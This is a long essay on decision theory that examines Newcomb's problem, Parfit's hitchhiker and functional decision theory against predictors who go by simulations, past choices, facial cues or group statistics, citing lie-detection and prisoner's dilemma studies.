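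Someone outside a decision problem can substitute different agents and see how each fares. An agent inside the problem can't do this, but Demski argues in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) that she can recover something like it by going back to an early stage of her own reasoning, when she was still uncertain about the forecast. Each stage gives a different account of what depends on what. Demski thinks none of these accounts is uniquely correct, though some have most of the properties we want. If he is right, we can't say whether a forecast depends on the agent's function without specifying how much she has computed.

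### Choosing a policy early

The most direct fix is for the agent to commit before she works out the forecast. A commenter on the 2011 post wondered whether she might prove that relying on any proof above a certain length leaves her with only $1,000, and so not search for longer proofs. Demski's version uses a logical inductor, a program whose probabilities improve the longer it runs. The agent runs it briefly and uses its rough probabilities to choose a policy for how to act on its later ones. Then she runs it longer and follows the policy.

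Suppose the agent has time for a million steps of reasoning, the predictor has time for a thousand, and the agent chooses her policy at step 100. She does not yet know the forecast, so she can still expect a one-boxing policy to go with a full box, and she chooses that policy. The predictor has time to repeat her first hundred steps, so it learns her policy and fills the box. By the millionth step she knows that the box is full, but she follows her policy and leaves the extra $1,000.

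She can also adapt to the predictor's exact rule. If the predictor fills the box whenever the probability of one-boxing is at least 95%, her best policy is to one-box just over 95% of the time. The box is then always full, and she collects the extra $1,000 in almost 5% of cases, for an average of nearly $1,000,050.

Demski himself calls the method "a dirty trick", because nothing in it determines how early the agent should choose her policy. At step 5,000 she may already know the forecast, while at step 3 her probabilities may be so poor that she picks a foolish policy. Richard_Ngo suggested in a comment that an even earlier stage of reasoning could decide how later stages choose. Martín Soto answered that each added stage better protects the agent from learning too much, but makes her rely more on a first choice made with less knowledge. Soto thinks there is no general solution, because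 the agent would already have to know which information she is better off without.

The method fails on the Troll Bridge problem however early the agent chooses her policy. She wants to cross a bridge, and a troll blows it up exactly when she is exploring, that is, trying something at random to learn what it does. Demski argues that she will end up refusing to cross. The argument uses Löb's theorem, which says that if a system proves "if X is provable, then X is true", it also proves X. Let X be "if I cross, the bridge blows up". If X were provable, the agent would cross only when exploring, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. So X is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, X is provable, and the agent doesn't cross. Choosing a policy earlier only delays this proof's effect on her. Demski had not checked the argument in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it in the comments.

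A different difficulty arises when the other party also chooses policies. The predictor in *Agent simulates predictor* has no aims of its own, but both players of the number game want money. If each commits early to writing 9, the numbers add up to 18 and both get nothing. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) asks how two UDT agents are supposed to predict and trust each other. Most accounts of how players settle into stable behaviour have them learn from repeated play, and in the prisoner's dilemma the only stable outcome these accounts allow is mutual defection.

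### Asymptotic decision theory

Asymptotic decision theory is meant for an agent who faces the same kind of problem over and over. An ordinary agent with a logical inductor learns the consequences of her actions by occasionally exploring. Exploration misleads her when the predictor is weak, because the predictor cannot foresee the rare rounds on which she explores. The contents of the box therefore don't depend on whether she is exploring, and she finds that two-boxing always pays $1,000 more. She two-boxes more and more often, the predictor learns to expect it, and she ends up with $1,000 a round.

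*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, which the LessWrong user Diffractor posted in 2018, describes an agent who avoids this. She has a list of simple strategies, such as "always one-box", and a list of *embedders*. An embedder is a hypothesis about the world in the form of a function: put in an agent, and it returns the payoff that agent would get. She proceeds in three stages:

- She puts herself into each embedder and discards those whose answer does not match the payoff she really gets.
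- Among the rest, she picks the embedder that promises her the most.
- She copies the strategy that does best in it.

When she puts "always one-box" into the true embedder, the predictor in it reasons about that strategy too. Even a weak predictor can predict that a program that always one-boxes will one-box, so the embedder returns $1,000,000. If she adopts this embedder, she one-boxes on every round. She asks how a different program would have fared in her place, with the forecast varying with the program, rather than what her act would bring given a forecast she has already calculated.

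The theory requires a finite list of embedders that includes the true one. Diffractor imagines a button that gives a shock each time the agent presses it. If the agent's list includes, for every number n, the hypothesis that the button gives n shocks and then rewards her forever, some of these hypotheses will still fit the evidence however many shocks she gets, and she will keep pressing. The theory also handles each choice separately, so it doesn't naturally plan a sequence of them. Diffractor found an error in the original proof that the agent does at least as well as every strategy on her list, and one of the theory's inventors accepted the correction. A weaker conjecture remained open, and Diffractor suspected that it was false. The agent also needs prompt feedback over many rounds, which someone who meets the boxes only once does not get.

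Infra-Bayesianism, an approach for agents whose hypotheses are too simple to describe the world in full, may offer another way to handle weak predictors. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on it, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that it basically solves Newcomb's problem and its relatives. With a weak predictor, though, the agent would also have to learn that her own long calculations can cost her money.

### Whether the problem is fair

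No decision theory can do well on every problem, because one can always invent a problem that punishes its followers. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore judge theories by fair problems, in which the payoff depends on what the agent decides, not on how she decides. A prize for people who choose the alphabetically first option *because* it comes first would be unfair. They argue that Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor considers only what the agent will choose.

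In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* (2018), Chris_Leong doubted that this defence covers a weak predictor, who can forecast only agents with simple enough algorithms. Two agents might both one-box, one after a short argument and the other after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow. The first would get $1,000,000 and the second might get nothing.

A commenter who claims to have invented the number game replied that the problem captures something real about bargaining, and that a theory could probably solve it without doing worse elsewhere. Chris_Leong expected such a theory to do worse on other problems. The commenter answered that an agent could first identify the kind of problem she faces and then apply whichever theory suits it. This answer leaves out when she would identify the problem. When someone suggested to Demski that an agent should look for such problems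 at the very start and decide immediately, he replied that her beliefs would then be too poor to recognise them.

Another objection, from the comments on the 2011 post, is that the predictor has an unfair "epistemic advantage" because it can trust the agent's formal system but she cannot trust the predictor's. Giving her a matching axiom would not solve this. If two such systems each proved the other consistent, each would also prove its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

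The standard of fairness has its own problems. Diffractor describes a game in which the agent may take one of two boxes. One is shiny, and the box itself is worth $10 to her. A predictor works out which box a follower of some particular theory would take and puts $1,000 in the other. The payoff depends only on which box is taken, so the game counts as fair. Yet followers of that theory reason that they will miss the $1,000 whatever they do, so they take the shiny box, while everyone else can take the plain one and get the $1,000.

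One commenter on Chris_Leong's question argued that the weak predictor looks fair over a long series of rounds in which both parties know what happened before. A predictor who learns from experience will eventually forecast any steady policy, whatever program produces it, so only the policy matters. This argument applies to the repeated problem rather than to Drescher's, and the predictor in the repeated problem no longer needs to understand the agent's reasoning, since her record of the agent's past choices may be enough.

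## A predictor that goes by the agent's past choices

Two records can matter in Newcomb's problem: the predictor's past accuracy and the agent's past choices. Yudkowsky and Soares introduce the predictor as someone who has made similar predictions before and got 99% of them right. From this record, the agent can learn that forecasts and choices are correlated, but not why. A predictor that bases its forecast on the agent's choices in earlier games needs no model of how she thinks.

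Stephen Casper argues in *Dissolving confusion around functional decision theory* that a predictor that goes by the agent's past choices shows a gap in Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of subjunctive dependence. He imagines an agent who enters the world with fixed source code. The predictor cannot read the code, but it watches what she does, perhaps in other problems like Newcomb's, and infers what sort of code she probably runs. It can then forecast her choice better than chance without knowing what function she computes. He concludes that the case falls outside the definition, which covers two systems computing the same function, but "has the same effect".

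### A hundred earlier games

Another LessWrong user disagreed and gave an example. A predictor called Omega has watched the agent play Newcomb's problem 100 times. It predicts one-boxing, and fills the opaque box, if she one-boxed in more than 50 of those games. Omega has no model of her and only counts her past choices. But she ran the same decision function in all 100 games as she runs now, so the tally is 100 and the box is full if that function returns one-boxing, and the tally is 0 and the box is empty if it returns two-boxing. Δ is therefore 1, and one-boxing is better by $999,000, just as it is against a perfect simulation.

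Even the strict reading can cover this case, because Omega is in the position of the scribe in Paris and the agent's earlier selves are in the position of the calculator. Casper accepted the reply and said he had ended up criticising a definition closer to MacAskill's than to the paper's. But he added that Yudkowsky and Soares had never given an example with such a slight connection between predictor and agent.

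However, the 100 games are an easy version of Casper's case, because the agent faced the same problem every time. Suppose Omega has only seen her play the prisoner's dilemma against psychological twins. The argument for cooperating there is the argument for one-boxing with the names changed. If she decides by that argument, she one-boxes exactly when she cooperated, so the forecast still depends on her function. Now suppose Omega has only seen that she returns borrowed books. This might be a good guide to whether she one-boxes, but she can't deduce that she returned the books from the fact that her function outputs one-boxing. Observing her past behaviour creates this kind of dependence only if the reasoning she uses to choose between the boxes also produced that behaviour.

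### Two-boxing almost half the time

An agent who knows Omega's rule can do better than always one-boxing. If she one-boxes just over half the time, Omega keeps filling the box, and she collects the extra $1,000 in nearly half the games. Her average approaches

½ × $1,000,000 + ½ × $1,001,000 = $1,000,500.

The LessWrong user who described this strategy learned it from Soares. The strategy assumes that the agent meets only Omegas that go by her past choices, since one that simulated her would predict when she would take both boxes.

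The strategy also requires her function to return different acts in different games, which a deterministic function can't do if its input is always the same. One solution is to include a count of the games in the input. Suppose Omega looks at the last 100 games, and she repeats a fixed cycle of 51 one-boxings and 49 two-boxings. Any 100 games in a row then contain exactly 51 one-boxings, so the box is always full once she has completed a cycle, and she averages $1,000,490.

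If she cannot count, she can toss a biased coin, but a coin that only slightly favours one-boxing is a bad choice. With a 51% chance of one-boxing in each game, her tally would be 50 or lower about 46% of the time, and the box would then be empty. She does best with a chance of about 71%. Her tally is then 50 or lower less than once in 100,000 games, and she averages about $1,000,280 per game.

### Choices made by an earlier procedure

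The argument from the 100 games fails for choices that the agent's present function did not produce. Suppose she has changed how she makes decisions, and she one-boxed in 60 of the 100 games under her old procedure. Those 60 choices are enough for the predictor to fill the box whatever her present function returns, so Δ is 0 and she should take both boxes. Suppose instead that she one-boxed in only 40 games under the old procedure, and her present function made the other 60 choices. Then she one-boxed in all 100 games if the function returns one-boxing and in only 40 if it returns two-boxing, so Δ is 1.

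| Old one-boxings | Old two-boxings | Choices by the present function | Tally if it returns one-boxing | Tally if it returns two-boxing | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 40 | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 60 | 100 | 40 | 1 |
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 55 | 45 | 1 |

In the last row, the old procedure made 90 of the choices, but they nearly cancel out, so the ten recent ones determine the forecast. Δ therefore depends on more than the share of choices that the present function made.

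If Omega filled the box with a probability equal to the share of one-boxing among the agent's 100 past choices, each of those choices made by the agent's present decision function would add 0.01 to Δ. One such choice would be enough to make one-boxing better, by $9,000, because FDT's threshold is only 0.001.

An agent may be unsure whether she has changed how she decides. Suppose she gives probability c to having used her present function all along, and the remaining probability to having made every recorded choice by a procedure she has since abandoned. Her Δ is then c, and she should one-box if c is above 0.001. A person who has just read about FDT and given up two-boxing may be quite sure that she made her old choices by different reasoning. If she two-boxed in all 100 games, then under FDT she should take both boxes again, and she gets $1,000.

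### Agents who remember

Most agents remember earlier games and learn gradually, rather than switching procedures on a particular day. We can describe such an agent as running one fixed function that takes her memories as part of its input, but then the input in game 101 differs from the input in game 7.

Yudkowsky and Soares rule out only different outputs for the same input. In their formula, an agent who observes something new sets a different node. She asks what follows if the function returns one-boxing on the new observations, rather than on the old ones. If the number of the game affects her reasoning, setting the output for game 101 leaves her other 100 choices unchanged, so Δ is 0 and she should take both boxes.

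Casper raised a similar case in his answer to the example, in which he has one-boxed 100 times and may now change his strategy. If he wants to outwit Omega, he should not regard its forecast as dependent on what he does next. He defined dependence as a correlation that a change of source code could not destroy, and he thought this definition clearly gives that result. He found the result less clear under Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, and asked whether he would have to say that he and Omega were dependent "so far" or wait until the last game to find out.

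The other user replied that the two definitions agree. Neither gives full dependence if the agent's code changes, or if the code stays the same but may choose differently each time because it reads the record as an observation. This seems right, and considering one output at a time resolves Casper's puzzle about "so far". The forecast for game 101 can depend on what the function returned in earlier games without depending on what it returns now.

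Remembering the earlier games does not always break the dependence. If an agent knows that this is game 101 but never uses the fact, she can replace "101" with "7" throughout her reasoning, as the twins exchanged "red" and "blue", and Δ is still 1. She cannot do this if she reasons, "My tally is already 100, so I can safely take both boxes," because that step would have been false in game 7. A simulating predictor would give the simulation her present memories and foresee the step, but Omega only counts her past choices.

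In a note, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a whole policy instead of a single act. Such an agent would plan all her games against Omega together. If each forecast uses the previous 100 games and she knows that game 101 is the last, she would plan to one-box often enough to fill the box and then two-box in game 101. Ordinarily, knowing which round is the last can undermine cooperation in every earlier round, because each player foresees the final betrayal and has less reason to cooperate before it. That does not happen here, because Omega looks only at her past choices and so does not foresee the final two-boxing.

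### Reputation

An agent may also one-box to influence later predictions. If Omega will base tomorrow's prediction on the agent's past choices, today's choice is one of its causes. CDT already takes such effects into account, so no special theory of dependence is needed.

Suppose the convert has 100 two-boxings on her record, Omega always uses the last 100 games, and she expects to play many more. She one-boxes 51 times in a row, finds the box empty each time, and gives up $51,000. One-boxings then make up 51 of her last 100 choices, so from the next game on she can keep the box full. A CDT agent with the same record and expectations would also one-box in this case.

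In a single final game whose result nobody will use, reputation gives the agent no reason to one-box. FDT can still recommend one-boxing, but only if the function she is now running also produced the choices already in the record, from an input that her reasoning treats as equivalent to the current one. An agent concerned for her reputation considers how her choice will affect the future record, while an FDT agent may also consider what the existing record would have contained if her function had returned something else.

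In a variant with memory loss, the two differ even when more games are to come. Suppose the agent forgets each game as soon as it ends and never knows how many she has played. A CDT agent evaluates each choice while holding her other choices fixed. If she expects to two-box in all the others, one-boxing once only raises the tally from 0 to 1, which achieves nothing. If she expects to one-box in all the others, two-boxing once still leaves the tally at 99, so she may as well take the extra $1,000. Her one choice would have much chance of changing a forecast only if she expected the others to be fairly evenly divided. She can therefore go on two-boxing indefinitely and get $1,000 a game.

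An FDT agent in the same position receives the same input every time, so she imagines all her choices changing together, and she one-boxes. This resembles an election, in which one vote rarely decides the result but many people may reach their decision by the same reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares list the ability to form voting coalitions as one of FDT's advantages.

### A program that looks for patterns

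Real predictors of this kind usually look for patterns instead of counting a total. In a rock-paper-scissors example from the software company Wolfram, the program stores an opponent's past sequences of moves, trains on them, and estimates how likely each next move is. It then works out the expected payoff of each reply.

Aaronson wrote an even simpler program for a class at Berkeley. People typed F or D, and the program guessed the next key. It was right 70% to 80% of the time, because people who try to type at random alternate too often and fall into other patterns. Aaronson could not beat it even though he knew exactly how it worked. One student held it to 50% and said he had "just used his free will". Docs.rs' *aaronson-oracle 0.1.0*, a software package named after the experiment, uses n-grams, which means it predicts the next choice from what has usually followed the same short sequence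 of choices before.

Suppose a program like this decides whether to fill the opaque box by looking at an agent's past choices. Her last three choices were one box, one box and two boxes. The program looks up what she did after earlier runs of one, one, two and ignores the rest of her record. If she chooses by habit, and the same habit produced those earlier choices, then the prediction depends on what the habit makes her choose after this sequence. If the program is right 75% of the time whichever choice that is, Δ is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and one-boxing is better by $499,000.

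But a person can stop and think instead of following her habit. This led to a disagreement in the comments on *FDT only applies to embedded agents*. A commenter pointed out that a model with only 100 parameters can predict people at rock-paper-scissors, and that any edge over chance is enough to matter. The post's author replied that such a program predicts only a player's fast, habitual responses, and that she can use a different method or a source of true randomness whenever she likes. The author would therefore take both boxes in a Newcomb version of the game. The commenter answered that a player who two-boxes because she thinks the predictor is bad becomes predictable, which makes the predictor better.

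Which of them is right depends on how the player made her earlier choices. If she has always followed habit and now overrides it for the first time, her present reasoning produced none of her record, so Δ is 0 and she should take both boxes. If she went through the author's argument in every earlier game, the record consists of that argument's conclusions, and the program will have learned them. She has to ask what the program would have learned if the argument had reached the opposite conclusion, and she should one-box unless her reasoning depends on which game it is.

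In rock-paper-scissors itself, the player wants the program to predict wrongly. If the program doesn't choose its moves randomly, and she has a copy of it and time to run it, she can calculate its next move and win every time by playing whatever beats it. Unlike Drescher's weak predictor, a pattern-matching program cannot predict this, because it uses only her past moves. In the Newcomb version, she can run the copy in the same way and take both boxes whenever she calculates that the opaque one is full. Each time, she gains $1,000 and adds an instance of two-boxing to the record that the program uses for later predictions.

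## A predictor that reads faces and other psychological cues

A predictor who has never met the agent has no record of her choices, but he may be able to tell from her face what she is going to do. Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit, has such a predictor. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops. He will take her to town if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine and give it to him when they arrive. Nothing will force her to pay once she is there, but he can detect lies with 99% accuracy and drives away if he thinks she is lying. Dying in the desert would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000.

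A CDT agent who reaches the town sees nothing to gain by paying. An EDT agent also keeps the money, because she already knows she is safe and would learn from paying only that she is $1,000 poorer. Both can work this out in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there.

An FDT agent pays. For her, the lift takes the place of the full box, so P₁ is the probability of getting it if her function returns "pay" once she is in town, and P₂ the probability if it returns "refuse". If the driver is 99% accurate in both cases, Δ is 0.98, and the two outputs are worth:

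- Paying: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- Refusing: 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000

Paying is better by $979,010. The advantage is $10 larger than in Newcomb's problem because she pays only if the driver takes her.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes in another setting, since the agent already knows that the driver has helped her when she decides whether to pay. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver and take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that they treat the cases differently because death in the desert is vivid and a hitchhiker who refuses to pay betrays someone who saved her life. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the common feeling that she should pay is weak evidence for FDT, because it may come from gratitude or honesty.

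### From the decision to the driver

The driver does not need to know anything about how the hitchhiker reasons. Her decision can affect the lift in four steps:

1. Her decision function returns "pay" or "refuse" for the situation in which she is safe in town.
2. In the desert, she works out which it will be.
3. What she expects of herself affects her face and voice as she promises.
4. The driver reads her face and voice, and takes her or leaves her.

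In step 2, the hitchhiker predicts her own action. The driver is like the scribe in Paris, who only copies what the calculator displays, so even the strict reading of subjunctive dependence covers him, as long as the hitchhiker actually works out what her function will return. Steps 3 and 4 are ordinary causation. Only step 2 requires FDT's wider notion of dependence, because her thoughts in the desert depend on what her function returns for a situation she has not yet reached.

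The driver's 99% accuracy doesn't guarantee step 2, because a lie detector tests what a speaker believes. Suppose a hitchhiker promises sincerely without thinking ahead, and notices only in town that she has nothing to gain by paying. She told no lie for the driver to detect. If she would have promised just as sincerely whatever her function returned in town, Δ is 0 and under FDT she should keep the money. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude this possibility for their CDT and EDT agents by assuming that those agents are smart enough to know what they would do.

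Partial foresight gives a value in between. Suppose she is right 90% of the time about what she will do, whichever it is, and the driver is right 99% of the time about what she expects. Then

- P₁ = 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892
- P₂ = 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.108

Δ is 0.784, and paying is better by $783,108. Every step has to work to some extent, because Δ falls to 0 if her foresight is no better than a coin toss, her face shows nothing, or the driver isn't looking.

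In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) considers a driver who is right only 70% of the time. Paying then has an expected value of −$300,700, and refusing −$700,000. Topper compares the driver's judgement to reputation. In standard game theory, a player's action can affect her reputation only in later rounds, but if others can partly see her plan, the plan affects her reputation in the current round.

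Topper argues that people really are "semi-transparent" in this way, since otherwise poker would only be a matter of studying the cards. But poker is a doubtful example, because what a player's face reveals need not be a decision. Her nervousness may reveal that she has a weak hand, and she would have had the same hand whatever she decided to do next.

### Cues that would have been the same anyway

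Suppose the hitchhiker fidgets whenever she talks to strangers, and the driver distrusts people who fidget, perhaps with good reason if anxious people break more promises. She would have fidgeted whether her function returned "pay" or "refuse", so Δ is 0, and if he takes her anyway, she should keep the $1,000. Another hitchhiker might fidget in exactly the same way because she plans to cheat and is afraid he will notice. She would have sat still if she had meant to pay, so his forecast depends on her function. The driver may be unable to tell the two hitchhikers apart, but an FDT agent has to know why she is fidgeting to decide whether to pay.

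A practised poker face breaks the connection at step 3. The hitchhiker knows what she will do but looks the same either way, so Δ is again 0. A driver who finds blank faces suspicious will leave her behind even if she would have paid. An FDT agent who intends to pay would therefore prefer her face to show that intention.

In MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the predictor in Newcomb's problem has painted the transparent box green, knowing that green is the agent's favourite colour and that she will struggle not to pick the box up. The paint is a cue that also helps to cause her choice. If the predictor relies on the colour alone, he would have expected two-boxing even if her function had returned one-boxing despite the paint. Δ is then 0, and FDT recommends taking both boxes.

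MacAskill counts this against FDT, because he thinks the case for one-boxing never depended on how the predictor makes the forecast. Demski had suggested to him that FDT's supporters could accept two-boxing in such cases. That seems reasonable for the green box, since an agent who resists the temptation finds the opaque box empty and gets nothing. However, a more careful predictor might compare how much she likes green with how persuasive she finds the argument for one-boxing. He would then be analysing her reasoning, as Omicron does, and would have forecast one-boxing if the argument were going to outweigh her liking for green, so Δ could be close to 1 even though the box is painted the same colour.

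### Faking

The hitchhiker would like to promise convincingly and then keep the money. Suppose she can look sincere 90% of the time when she expects to refuse, and the driver cannot tell this look from real sincerity. If her function returns "refuse", her chance of a lift is

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892,

compared with 0.99 if it returns "pay". Δ falls from 0.98 to 0.098, because the driver's judgement now mostly tracks how well she acts. Paying is still better by $97,010, and only an almost perfect actor would do better to refuse.

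A driver who is accurate overall may still be fooled by a few such actors. Suppose he believes every honest promise, and of every 100 people who plan to cheat him, 99 always give themselves away and one never does. He catches 99% of cheats, but the one good actor gets a lift whatever her function returns. Her Δ is 0, so under FDT she should keep the money, while the others have a Δ of 1 and should pay. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that she is the good actor has a Δ of 0.99 and should also pay.

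Some theorists think evolution has made faking difficult. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) discuss the theory that emotions such as sympathy and gratitude make people generous even to their own disadvantage, and also produce expressions that are hard to imitate. They mention that the theory has a weakness, because any mutation that let cheats produce the same expressions easily would spread.

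Even an expression that nobody can fake may not depend on the decision. If gratitude causes both a warm smile and the later payment, then gratitude is a common cause, like the lesion in the smoking lesion problem. A hitchhiker who felt equally grateful but whose decision function returned "refuse" would have smiled just as warmly. For a prediction based on the smile to depend on her decision, the smile has to change with what she expects herself to do.

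Pragmatic FDT allows for the hitchhiker's limits as an actor. Ideally she would only appear fully trustworthy. If she can't manage that, her best option may be to become genuinely willing to pay by concentrating on her gratitude to the driver. This is good advice, but it doesn't require FDT. A CDT agent would do the same if she could, because changing her motives before the driver decides causes him to help her. Topper's FDT agent doesn't need to change her motives, because she already expects to pay and can truthfully say so.

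### How well people detect lies

No human driver is likely to be right 99% of the time. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who tried to tell lies from truths in real time without training or special aids. The judges were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly classified 61% of true statements and 47% of lies.

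*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) describes a typical lie-detection experiment, in which students are videotaped giving true or deliberately false accounts of their attitudes or of events they have witnessed, and other people watch the tapes and judge whether the accounts are true. Individual viewers barely differ in ability. Professionals seem to have no advantage either. A review of 108 studies found that police officers, detectives and judges were no more accurate than students.

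A driver with this level of skill would believe 61% of honest promises and 53% of dishonest ones. If the whole difference came from the hitchhiker's decision, Δ would be 0.08, and paying would still be better by $79,390.

However, these experiments don't establish that it would come from her decision. They test only whether lies show and whether others notice. The speakers already know whether they are telling the truth about the past or their own attitudes, so they don't have to foresee a choice. Some of what the judges respond to may also have little to do with lying. The same paper reports a correlation of 0.59 between seeming incompetent and seeming deceptive, so a speaker who always seems incompetent may seem deceptive even when she is honest. Researchers who examined 158 possible cues to deception found that most had no connection with lying and the rest were generally weak.

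### Predicting cooperation after a conversation

Experiments with the prisoner's dilemma are closer to the hitchhiker's situation, because the judges have to predict a choice. In 1993, Frank, Gilovich and Regan had 99 strangers talk in groups of three for 30 minutes. The participants knew that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each other. They could promise to cooperate, but the promises were not binding. Two cooperators got $2 each and two defectors got $1 each, while someone who defected against a cooperator got $3 and left the other with nothing. Anyone who planned to defect therefore had a reason to seem cooperative. Participants still predicted the choices of the other two in their group better than chance.

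*We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) combined these results with two replications by other researchers and three new studies. The six experiments had about 700 participants and nearly 1,400 predictions, with conversations of 10 to 30 minutes. The odds that someone predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high for partners who cooperated as for partners who defected, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57. The same calculation for Bond and DePaulo's figures gives a ratio of about 1.39. If people expected 60% of defectors to cooperate, a ratio of 2.19 would mean they expected about 77% of cooperators to do so. Δ would then be about 0.17 if the difference came entirely from the partners' decisions.

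The results varied widely. One of Sparks and colleagues' own studies found no ability to predict, with a ratio of 0.90, while another found a ratio of 4.0. The analysis left out players who said they would defect, so their declarations did not inflate the figures.

Manson and colleagues made one important change by announcing the game only after 105 students had talked for ten minutes in groups of three. The students had been told only that they would be making small talk. Each could keep $3 or give it to a partner, who would receive double. The students correctly guessed how their partners had treated them 109 times out of 206, when chance would have given about 108. Four gestures that earlier research had linked to untrustworthiness (crossing the arms, leaning back, and touching the hands or face) predicted neither the choices nor the guesses.

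We would expect this contrast if people reveal their decisions by foreseeing them. Someone who does not know that a game is coming has no choice to foresee, so her face can show only her character and mood, and these students apparently learned nothing useful from either. But the experiments also differed in other ways. Players who expected a game could exchange promises, and some talked for three times as long. Manson and colleagues' students chose their own moves before guessing their partners', and 87% of their guesses matched their own moves, so they may simply have assumed that others would act as they had. In two earlier experiments with unannounced games, people did guess with some accuracy, although in one of them only those who were generally trusting did so.

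A conversation may also cause the choices that the players then predict. Two people who get on well may both decide to cooperate, and each may guess that the other will, so the friendly conversation would be a common cause of the guess and the choice. To investigate this, experimenters could secretly tell some players, before the conversation, that they will get a bonus for defecting. If their partners then expected defection more often, the partners would be responding to what the players planned, and not just to the players' usual manner or how friendly the conversation was.

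Planning to cheat might even make a person more appealing. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* predicted that people would do no better than chance at choosing partners who would cooperate, but found that they were more likely to reject a partner who intended to cooperate than one who intended to defect. If the defectors were always more charming, their charm creates no subjunctive dependence. If they became more charming because they planned to defect, Δ is negative, and a hitchhiker like them would be more likely to get a lift if her function returned "refuse".

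### A shrewd human predictor

Pragmatic FDT also considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is a perceptive person with a good instinct for who will one-box. The agent would like him to understand that she will one-box if he is perceptive enough to see this, and will two-box otherwise. This is hard to convey without saying it, though people who know each other well might manage. Pragmatic FDT therefore usually recommends two-boxing. The predictor foresees this, and the agent gets $1,000.

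There is little evidence on whether acquaintance helps. In one of Sparks and colleagues' studies, a small group of acquainted players was right 70% of the time, below the 74.5% expected by chance. In one of the earlier replications, another small group of acquainted players was right every time.

With Newcomb's payoffs, the recommendation to two-box seems too quick. Pragmatic FDT accepts that the agent's decision process is really connected to this predictor's forecast. If he is only as accurate as Bond and DePaulo's average judge, but all his skill comes from reading her decision, Δ is 0.08 and one-boxing is better by $79,000. If he is instead responding to her manner or to traits she was born with, Δ is 0. Even if she suspects this, she should one-box as long as she thinks there is more than a 1 in 80 chance that he is reading her decision.

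## A predictor that goes by nationality, genes or other group statistics

A predictor may know nothing about the agent herself, only which group she belongs to and how its members usually choose. MacAskill bases an objection to FDT on such predictors in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. Someone who knows only an agent's nationality can then forecast her choice better than chance, and MacAskill thinks this is enough to create a Newcomb problem. His objection has four steps:

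1. Most of the ways in which someone could predict a choice do not involve running the agent's algorithm or representing it.
2. If a predictor does neither, FDT treats the match between forecast and choice as a mere correlation and gives the same advice as CDT.
3. FDT therefore recommends two-boxing in most Newcomb problems.
4. The intuition in favour of one-boxing was supposed to motivate FDT, and it never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. So FDT loses much of its motivation.

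MacAskill considers whether FDT's supporters could require only that the predictor run an algorithm similar to the agent's, but a predictor who knows only her nationality doesn't run one. They could instead say that the forecast still depends subjunctively on her decision. He replies that nobody can check this until FDT has an account of subjunctive dependence, and that the lack of one makes FDT "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note". Demski answers that CDT has the same problem, because it takes causal structure as given. He admits that people may find it easier to believe in a method for learning causal structure than in one for learning subjunctive dependence.

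Step 2 does not hold in general. A predictor who counts the agent's past choices or reads her facial expression does not run her algorithm either, but his forecast can still depend on her decision function if that function produced the choices or the expression. Nationality is a better example for MacAskill because the agent's reasoning did not make her Scottish.

### An agent who knows her nationality

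Suppose that equal numbers of Scots and English have played. Of the Scots, 90% took one box, and of the English, 90% took both. The predictor fills the box for every Scot and leaves it empty for every English player. He is then right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, and the players average these winnings:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Scots | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
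| English | $0 | $1,000 |
| All players | $900,000 | $101,000 |

One-boxers are far richer overall, but among the Scots, and also among the English, two-boxers are $1,000 richer. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. An agent who knows she is Scottish should look only at the first row.

An EDT agent who knows her nationality takes both boxes. If she is Scottish, she already knows that the box is full, so one-boxing would give her no further evidence of that. If she is English, she already knows that it is empty. A commenter on MacAskill's essay pointed out that an English one-boxer has no chance of finding the million. CDT and FDT also recommend taking both boxes, so the example does not show an FDT agent giving up money that a CDT or EDT agent would have won.

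The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez would deny that this is a Newcomb problem. According to Gallow's review of an essay collection, *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, Bermúdez uses the name only where EDT and CDT disagree. He thinks they agree in realistic cases, because the agent can find out whatever is readily available about the prediction before she decides, and then learns nothing new from her choice. If he is right about the name, MacAskill's third step wrongly counts many cases as Newcomb problems. But Gallow also observes that the contributors to the collection use the name inconsistently, and little should depend on it. MacAskill can still ask whether one-boxing looks attractive to someone who knows that the predictor went by nationality.

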